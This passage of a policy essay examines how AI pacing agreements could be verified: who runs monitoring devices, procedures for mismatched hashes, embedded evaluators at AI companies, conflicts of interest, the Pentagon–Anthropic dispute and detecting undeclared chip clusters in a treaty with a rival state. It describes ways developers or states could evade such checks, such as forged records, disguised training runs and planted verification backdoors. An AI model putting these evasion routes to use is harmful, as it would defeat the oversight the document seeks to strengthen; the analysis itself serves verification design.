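| Who holds the keys | Company | Government | The body | Each side holds one, and a result needs both |
| Who sees raw data | Company; auditors see samples | Government staff, unless an information barrier prevents it | The body's staff, with the same exception | Company; the government's device reads samples in a sealed room |
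| Who receives alarms | Company, with an automatic copy to the government | Government, then the company | The body, which tells both | Both at once |
| Who approves updates | Company, after government review | Government, after company review | The body, after both have reviewed them | Both |
| Who can switch it off | Company | Government | The body | Either side |

The developer can stop any of these devices because it controls the building's electricity. The agreement should therefore treat a device going silent as a warning. Each device could send a signed message every minute, and the developer would have to explain any gap.

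The company-run arrangement is the cheapest and exposes the fewest secrets. It could work for a domestic rule backed by penalties for false records, and IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce domestic limits without any new technology. Its main weakness is that the company holds the key used to sign reports, so it could sign false ones. A chip that signs reports without releasing the key would help, although the company would still have physical access to the chip.

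If the government runs the tool, it needs a lot of staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at a cluster day and night takes at least four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and sick leave. Watching ten clusters this way would take about 50 people.

An independent body could serve several companies that don't want to show one another their records, but it would hold all their secrets. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, for example, sorts information into six levels, from public to known only to a small internal group, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

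Paired devices let either side block a result on purpose, and they also fail more often by accident. If each device is out of order 1% of the time, at least one of the two will be out of order for about seven days a year, compared with under four for a single device. Adding a third device and accepting any two matching results would cut this to less than three hours a year if the faults were unrelated, but two of the three operators could then collude against the third.

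### When a hash doesn't match

The choice of operator matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the government picks a hash that the tap recorded on 12 May. The developer supplies the traffic, both computers in the audit facility hash it, and the result doesn't match. Changing a single bit changes the whole hash, so the mismatch could mean anything from a worn-out hard drive to a forged record. The network-tap design leaves the next steps open, but the parties could agree on a procedure like this:

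1. **Automatic recheck.** Software tries to repair the record, and nobody has to decide anything.
2. **Search for another copy.** The developer has a few days, fixed in the agreement, to find a backup.
3. **Comparison of the hash lists.** Engineers from both sides check that they recorded the same hash in May.
4. **A larger sample.** The government draws more hashes from the same period, up to an agreed limit. The developer can't refuse.
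5. **Fuller disclosure.** A panel chosen in advance decides whether inspectors may read job logs and repair records in the sealed facility and interview technicians.
6. **A finding.** The panel reports an error, a breach or an unexplained loss.

If a record doesn't match its hash, the recheck can try many altered versions, because any version that matches must be the original. If the hash covers 100 packets of 1,500 bytes each, the record contains 1.2 million bits. Software that hashes a gigabyte a second could try flipping each bit in turn in about three minutes. Repairing two wrong bits this way could take more than three years, so a badly damaged record would need a backup. The software could also shift the boundaries between groups of packets, in case the developer's recorder had missed a packet.

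The developer has its own copy of the tap's hashes, so the two sides can compare lists. They could sign and exchange a hash of the whole list every evening, which would let them check later whether either had altered its copy. The developer checks the hashes as they arrive, so it should notice a faulty tap or recorder at once. A fault is much easier to believe if the developer reports it before anyone knows which hashes the government will pick, rather than after seeing the selection.

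A larger sample helps to separate bad luck from a pattern. Suppose testing has shown that honest storage loses one record in 100,000. A monthly check of 3,000 records would then find a bad one about once in three years, and two in the same month less than once a century. After a first mismatch, the government could draw 30,000 more hashes and check that the traffic matched, without rerunning any jobs. An honest developer would have a 26% chance of another bad record. If the developer had forged 0.1% of its records, the government would expect to find about 30. A failed drive can destroy thousands of records at once, so the engineers would have to check whether the bad records shared a drive or belonged to the same job.

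The panel's membership depends on who runs the tool. In a domestic scheme, a government agency could make the finding and the company could appeal to a court. Companies in a pact could leave the finding to the independent body. If each side runs its own device, neither can impose its interpretation on the other, so they need to agree on an outside expert or a default rule before the first alarm.

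An "unexplained loss" needs consequences too, or a cheat would destroy any incriminating records. The agreement could count the chip time behind a missing record as undeclared and require larger samples for the next six months. An honest developer could tolerate this after one drive failure, but a cheat who kept losing records would soon have too much undeclared time to stay within the limit.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

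Inspectors already working at the company could investigate such an alarm much faster than a team arriving from outside. In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps towards pacing AI development, starting with embedded evaluators. These evaluators would have continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both its finished models and how it trains them. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

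Amodei thinks the first step is the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's access had begun. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

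METR is the only outside evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, but those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. CNA also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks.

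OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They may see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the projects are short and limited to fixed subjects. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and METR's first assessment covers a single large training run.

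Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of the pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regard the agreements as a retreat. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview. Apollo can publish what it learns in those interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

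### What people can check that instruments can't

A tap and a rerun can show that a cluster answered requests with a declared model, but not who benefited from the answers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies spend at least 70% of their computing on outside customers, which would leave less for automated research. A company could evade this by paying another firm to generate training data with the company's model and send the data back, and every instrument would record ordinary inference. An evaluator with employee-like access could read the contract, see where the training data came from and question the engineers who used it.

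People can also measure progress itself. In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help with the research was a large part of the reason. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic gave the researchers internal data over about 11 weeks and that they also interviewed staff. A power meter could have recorded a constant load throughout this speedup. The estimate is rough (about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate), but it is much closer to what a pacing agreement would try to control than a count of operations is.

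Other people can't fully check METR's work, however. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said the study had begun before the embedded evaluators' work and was separate from it.

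Evaluators have far more material than they can read. After the July attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

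The examiners also have clearer rules to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an evaluator could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of a model. Evaluators can still check narrower claims, such as whether a company ran a promised test. They work best alongside instruments, which can monitor thousands of chips continuously and show evaluators where to look. Instruments could also use information that METR can't see. For example, the compute formula needs a model's active parameter count. Anthropic's ban on sharing architecture probably keeps that number from METR, but a sealed machine could do the calculation.

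### Who would pay for the research

The devices may be a small part of the cost, and a developer could easily afford taps at the edge of a data centre. Research is harder to fund because, as IFP argues, most of it is too far from a commercial product for industry to do alone. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology.

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which CAISI and industry would lead jointly. Philanthropists would also take part, and the consortium would plan the research and award grants. IFP leaves its membership rules and structure open. Philanthropists could run it without the government, but IFP thinks rival companies may not cooperate without government leadership, and officials know which claims a treaty would need to cover. IFP accepts that American involvement might make other governments trust the tools less. Ideally,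 those governments would take part or at least observe, but IFP thinks starting quickly is probably more important.

AIVEC would also run prize competitions. In the most ambitious one, each team would get a small computing cluster and make mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP doesn't expect the contestants to match a state's best hackers, so it wants intelligence agencies to attack the consortium's main project, a pilot data centre in which every part of the checking system works together.

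| Part of the plan | Cost or funding | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| A larger CAISI | At least $84 million a year, with 184 staff | About $10 million a year |
| Shared test hardware | Over $3 million for a rack-scale system; perhaps tens of millions for an ideal cluster | Separate pilots by Amodo and Lucid |
| Prize competitions | No total given; similar prizes for faster zero-knowledge proofs paid out over $4 million | Lucid and others are developing the mock-agreement contest |
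| Pilot verifiable data centre | No estimate given | A proposal |
| DARPA prototypes and NSF basic research | The NSF has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to a wider programme that could include this work | A joint programme on other AI safety problems |

*AI Forge*, a joint programme of the US military's research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI, invites university teams to work on understanding AI models, controlling them and making them resistant to attack. One of its topics, keeping a verifiable record of how developers trained and changed a model, would help verify that a model is the one that passed its tests. IFP wants a different programme, in which DARPA would build complete prototypes for checking how companies use their chips. Eight frontier AI companies attended AI Forge's planning workshop in January 2026, which shows that the three agencies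 can work with industry.

IFP also quotes RAND's estimates that a secure data centre would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full scale. These are only a rough guide to the cost of the verifiable data centre, because RAND's design is meant to prevent theft of model weights. IFP wants two separate facilities, since checking devices can give attackers more ways in.

Watching ten clusters day and night would take 50 people. IFP's budget for CAISI works out at about $457,000 per employee, including equipment and other costs. At that rate, the 50 staff would cost about $23 million a year, more than twice CAISI's present budget. METR is funded by donations and avoids charging the companies it evaluates, though developers give it free use of their models. Donations might support a few small teams of evaluators, but a permanent inspectorate would probably need public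 money or a compulsory levy on developers.

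## Conflicts of interest on the company side and the government side

A levy would make developers pay for their own inspection, but a developer can influence its inspectors without paying them. If its engineers help design the checking tool, they also help decide which claim it checks and how much it costs competitors.

### What a developer gains by helping

Without lying, a developer can influence which claim the parties choose to verify. Its engineers could correctly advise the government that an inference-only rule is easier to check than a limit on automated research, while knowing that the company's research agents would pass the inference-only check.

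Engineers who work on a tool learn what it can't detect. If the tool detects nine of ten ways to disguise training, a developer that knows nothing about it and picks a disguise at random has a 90% chance of getting caught, while one whose staff helped test it would pick the tenth. The government can reduce this advantage by setting the alarm thresholds and sampling times itself once the joint work is over, but that won't help with a disguise that the sensor can't detect at any setting.

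Developers may have even more influence over the methods behind a rule. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which CAISI, the government's testing centre, would work with developers on ways to measure how far AI is improving itself. The developers would supply many of the measurements. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) argues that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime. OpenAI's proposal would also let developers release a model without penalty if the centre missed its deadline for testing it, so a heavy workload at the centre would weaken the rule.

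A costly standard can also shut out competitors. If every developer needed a sealed audit facility costing $40 million, Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, would spend 0.06% of a year's revenue on it. A company with revenue of $100 million would spend 40%. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. For a pacing agreement, an exemption based on computing would work better than one based on revenue, since a well-funded start-up can have large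 clusters before it has any customers.

Suppliers also have a stake in which tools an agreement requires. A rule that relied on signed reports from chips might force developers to replace older chips, which would benefit the chipmaker. But a chipmaker might oppose features that put off foreign customers. In August 2025 Nvidia argued publicly against building kill switches or backdoors into its chips. Start-ups such as Amodo and Lucid Computing gain if their equipment becomes the standard, and lose if the parties decide a power meter is enough. To limit the influence of these interests, an agreement could specify what a tool must achieve, such as detecting 95% of the training jobs that a government red team hides, and let any supplier compete to meet that target.

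Tools built without developers would probably not work, because the design depends on what developers know about their own clusters. Khan accepts that industry has to contribute, because most of the expertise is inside the companies, but wants the public body to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text. For a joint tool, this would mean that developers supply data, build components and report faults, while the government chooses the claim to be verified, the pass mark and the people who test the tool by attacking it.

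### Promises that nobody had arranged to check

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for published evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

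The companies did much worse on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three questions. Eleven of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers counted only what companies had published, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments required publication. A company might reasonably keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The scores are better evidence of how much an outsider could confirm, which for weight security was very little. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. For secret matters such as weight security, that evidence could go to an inspector instead of the public.

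### Evaluators who need the company's permission

Outside evaluators could confirm some of this, but for now a company decides whether to give them access and for how long. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the example of SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's Astra model for biological risks before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, but SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its work.

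Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, says the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR has disclosed that free use of developers' products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In September, Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture also has a business promoting Anthropic's products to other firms, a possible conflict that neither company's press release mentioned.

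None of this proves that an evaluator has softened a finding. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring was openly critical, even though METR depends on OpenAI for access. But a company that can choose its evaluators and set their timetable may get a more favorable report without asking for one.

### Huawei and Boeing

In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened a centre in Banbury, England, to examine its own equipment for security flaws. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. In 2013 a parliamentary committee criticised this as self-policing. The government responded by creating an oversight board. A senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired it at first, and later the head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre did. Huawei and the phone companies that used its equipment had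 seats on the board. Outside auditors checked every year that the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The board strongly criticised Huawei in its March 2019 report. One product contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of the same encryption library. The centre still couldn't confirm in general that the source code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term, and it found that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems reported the year before. In Huawei's favour, the board also reported that the cyber security centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

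But honest reporting didn't get the equipment fixed quickly. When Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, the immediate reason was that American sanctions had cut off the company's supply of chips.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because it has too few specialists to check every part of an aircraft. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these employees and they reported to the agency. By the time it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing was choosing them and its managers were supervising them. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

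A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

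Huawei and Boeing both paid the people who checked their products, so payment alone can't explain why the results were so different. Government officials supervised Huawei's centre and published its findings every year, while Boeing's managers controlled the careers of the people acting for the FAA. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over appointments and prohibited interference, but an expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. Developer engineers on a joint verification team would face the same risk unless someone other than the developer decided their pay and promotion while they served.

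The British government also had less reason to protect Huawei than the FAA had to protect Boeing, one of America's largest exporters. An American agency inspecting an American AI developer would be in a position more like the FAA's.

### One government in several roles

The US government buys AI from its developers, restricts their exports, promotes them against foreign competition and sometimes litigates against them. Its dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show how these roles can interfere with one another.

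In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

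The Pentagon said that Anthropic, a private company, was trying to gain a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war. He said the company had wanted to approve operational decisions, since officers would have had to call it for an exception to its rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that the military can't plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

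Amodei (2026) maintains in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic never wanted a role in operational decisions and objected only to two broad kinds of use. The company says AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while the Pentagon found a replacement.

The courts have not settled the matter. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models the Pentagon had already installed. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law.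 Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

The second law is broader. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority required only a reasonable concern about the model, not evidence that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse.

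Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that this reasoning could extend to any supplier able to influence its own product. That could include a developer that had written software for a joint tool. If the Pentagon used the tool in its own data centres, a later dispute with the developer over contract terms might give the Pentagon grounds to remove the developer's code.

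The other dispute was over the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The department houses both CAISI and the office that controls exports. The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone to be sure of complying. Officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

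On 30 June the department lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his staff had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Engadget also cites reports that Amazon and other companies had prompted the restrictions by warning officials about the models. Amazon has invested in Anthropic but also develops competing models, so its motives are hard to judge from outside. OpenAI was also affected. Nolan reports that it had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that the model had similar capabilities.

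By September Lutnick was saying that Anthropic had "gotten religion" and repaired its relationship with the government. The Pentagon replied that it was still blacklisting Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. One department could therefore be working with a developer on a verification tool while another was trying to exclude that developer from government work.

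This would discourage the openness that joint engineering needs. If a developer told the project about a weakness in its systems, the Commerce Department might use the information to justify an export order. A Pentagon negotiator who could see from power readings that a cluster was half idle would know how badly the company needed a contract.

The government's interests could also make it too lenient. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos in April, while the designation was in force. Officials who rely on a model have a reason not to find that its developer broke an agreement, especially if stopping the model would help China catch up.

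### Testing the remedies

Having different people build and attack a tool directly addresses blind spots. Lucid's testbed already gives its host control of the attacks. But finding enough people is difficult. If barely 50 people work on verification technology, an even split would leave 25 on each side, and many of them would have worked together or hope to. The project could instead recruit attackers from network and hardware security and pay them whether or not they find a flaw.

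Pooled funding makes an evaluator less dependent on any one developer. Watching ten clusters day and night would cost about $23 million a year at the rate worked out earlier. If five developers split that equally, each would pay $4.6 million, and one developer's withdrawal would cut the budget by only a fifth. But all five might prefer lenient inspectors, so the payments should be compulsory and someone other than the developers should choose the inspectors. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself. This would remove the company's influence over its auditor but leave the government's own conflicts of interest.

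Publication rules need to be in place before anyone knows the results. They should fix the deadline, the permitted redactions and who settles disputes over them. Khan proposes giving a regulator the unredacted version, so that the regulator can check whether the company has hidden a failure by calling it a trade secret. Even a voluntary rule can help, as SecureBio's four days became public because it had adopted a standard under which evaluators are expected to disclose their working conditions. The rules must bind the government too, since in June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

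Staff rotation limits how close inspectors get to the company they inspect, and a cooling-off period stops them from using inspections to seek a job there. Both are hard to sustain in a small field. A team of 20 with two-year posts would lose ten people a year. If all ten wanted to join developers and had to wait a year, there would always be ten people waiting, equal to a fifth of today's specialists, and someone would probably have to pay them. Moving inspectors between companies instead would keep their skills in use, but they would take one developer's secrets to the next. It may be better to rotate them between inspection and research at the public body, and to apply the cooling-off period only to jobs at companies they have inspected.

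These measures mostly restrain companies. A law could restrain the government by placing the inspectors outside the departments that buy AI and control its export, and by barring those departments from using the tool's readings for other purposes. It could also require the government to give written reasons and a chance to respond before acting on a finding. Such procedures may fail under pressure. The appeals court decided that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required steps before excluding Anthropic was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). A developer would therefore be wise to insist on its own signed copy of every reading, so it could show a judge what the tool recorded.

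## When the other party is a rival state

A verification tool used between rival states has to produce evidence that each state itself finds convincing, because there is no judge above them to settle a dispute. A developer in dispute with its own government, by contrast, can show its signed readings to a judge.

Suppose the US government and an American developer finish a tool for the May cluster, and both trust it. Chinese officials have seen neither the design reviews nor the installation, so they know only that two American parties are satisfied. They also have to consider that the two might be working together. The government wants to catch a company that cheats on a domestic agreement, but it might want the same company to cheat on a treaty with China.

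A colluding government could do things that a company can't do alone, such as moving chips to a military base that inspectors may not enter, ordering a chipmaker to sign false reports, or making it a crime for employees to talk. Collusion also removes the domestic penalties, because a company that trains a banned model on its government's orders faces no fine and might even earn a contract. The only deterrent left is the rival state's response.

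Washington would have the same doubts about a tool built by Beijing and a Chinese developer. The Chinese government has wide powers over technology companies and has sent officials into laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, as The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains. These powers would help Beijing enforce an agreement at home, but it could also use them to make a company change its records.

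Much of the work on a domestic tool would still be useful in a treaty:

| Part of the domestic scheme | What the rival can reuse | What both states must do again |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Wording, units and methods of calculation | Agree on the limit and on what counts as a breach |
| Data formats | Published formats for job manifests and receipts | Check that the records match what the chips did |
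| Designs and source code | Everything published | Review them, compile the software and compare hashes |
| Test results | Methods of attack, and every flaw found | Repeat the tests with their own red teams |
| Devices and keys | Nothing | Choose copies at random, dismantle some, install the rest together and create new keys |

A failed test is more useful to a rival than a passed one, because a flaw is real whoever finds it, while a pass could mean that the testers were lenient or knew what to avoid. Some domestic tools would also have to be redesigned, because a Chinese official would not trust reports signed with an American chipmaker's keys, however much inspection was allowed. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on the network-tap system, argues that designers have to plan for a lack of trust from the bottom up.

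The measurements would also need recalibrating. Most of the experiments on power readings and reruns used Nvidia chips, and China is buying few of the H200s it is allowed to import. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China's efforts to develop competing chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A Chinese cluster might therefore contain processors whose normal behaviour American engineers have never measured.

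### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four kinds of joint work: verification methods, shared protocols such as standards for reporting incidents, research infrastructure, and model evaluations. For each, they consider whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They judge verification and protocols to be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but don't rank the two within each pair.

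Verification tools mostly confirm what a developer has already claimed, so they are safer to share with a rival than evaluation techniques. A rival would learn little about building a better model from a method for proving how much computing power a training run used. But it could improve its own models with the techniques evaluators use to draw out a model's full abilities.

Joint work on verification still carries risks. Inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and a partner could plant a "verification backdoor", as Bucknall and colleagues call it, to fake compliance later. Like Harack and colleagues, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing tools openly and offering prizes for finding flaws. Bucknall and colleagues' ranking covers only research, though, and running a finished tool in a rival's data centre would expose far more. They also leave the benefits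 of cooperation for others to study.

There are two precedents for limiting what a rival learns. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights, countries may use only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance. A power meter with an agreed sampling rate would limit what a rival learns about a data centre in the same way.

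Chinese and Western researchers have since written about verification together. Twelve of them published the US–China paper of 24 November 2026 through the Safe AI Forum, and two of the twelve, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, had also worked on the 2025 study. Shih and colleagues look at how governance goals can become checkable claims, and discuss three complementary approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The tools described so far fit these categories fairly well, with inspectors and embedded evaluators in the first, zero-knowledge proofs in the second, and network taps and attesting chips in the third. Two rival states could start with whichever approach they found least intrusive.

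The mechanisms for mutually trusted research vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues think that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and contact with public authorities and industry. They present the work as preparation for more capable AI systems that may call for more ambitious measures. Their paper commits neither government to anything, but it shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a description of the problem.

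### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Even a perfect tool on every known data centre would reveal nothing about a hidden one. Harack and colleagues describe the burden of proof for negative claims as asymmetric. One secret cluster would disprove the claim that none exists, but checking any number of declared clusters could not prove it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, sorted into three groups: those that require little or no access to the suspected country, those that require its permission, and those that depend on rules about advanced hardware. A state colluding with its companies could refuse or delay permission, so a rival would want to know how much it could detect from outside.

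A count of chips would have to be extremely accurate. In the earlier example, 10,000 hidden chips could finish the training run within a year, and that is only 0.05% of the frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 800 chips for a year, or 0.004%. The chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace to a company could do more than 400 of the larger runs at once. Governments with access to factory and sales records should do much better than outside researchers, but smuggled chips could still be missing from those records.

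Satellites also become unreliable for detecting sites with around 10,000 chips or fewer. Infrared images can help because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which cooling equipment has to release. But a state could hide the heat by putting the chips beside a steelworks or using a river to carry it away. Imagery is therefore more useful for finding suspicious buildings than for showing that a building has no hidden chips.

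Intelligence agencies could narrow the search for violations by tracking purchases and intercepting messages. If a state then accused its rival in public, it might have to reveal how it knew, and other countries could do little to check the accusation. An agreement could instead let each state demand a fixed number of inspections a year without giving its reasons.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree in 1963 on how many inspections to allow each year to check for underground nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish a test from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections and Washington wanted seven. This was one of several differences, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests. Suppose, in the case of AI, that 20 buildings look suspicious and one contains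 hidden chips. Inspecting seven at random would have a 35% chance of including that building and inspecting three would have a 15% chance, but engineers can't determine which chance is enough.

The article also argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Better AI software would find more violations in the same monitoring data, but it would also infer more secrets, so the inspected state would share less data. Domestic opponents of the agreement could then use the remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

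Whistleblowers can reveal a site that looks ordinary from the air. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people in the secret, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If 20 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. The chance is the same with 200 people who each have a 0.1% chance of reporting. The 1% is only illustrative, and a state would choose loyal staff and threaten them with prison. The United Nations paper recommends protections that let employees confirm or contradict their employers' claims, but a law that protects employees is of little use if the same government is running the secret project. Employees would need a safe way to contact the other state or an international body, and probably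 somewhere to go afterwards.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

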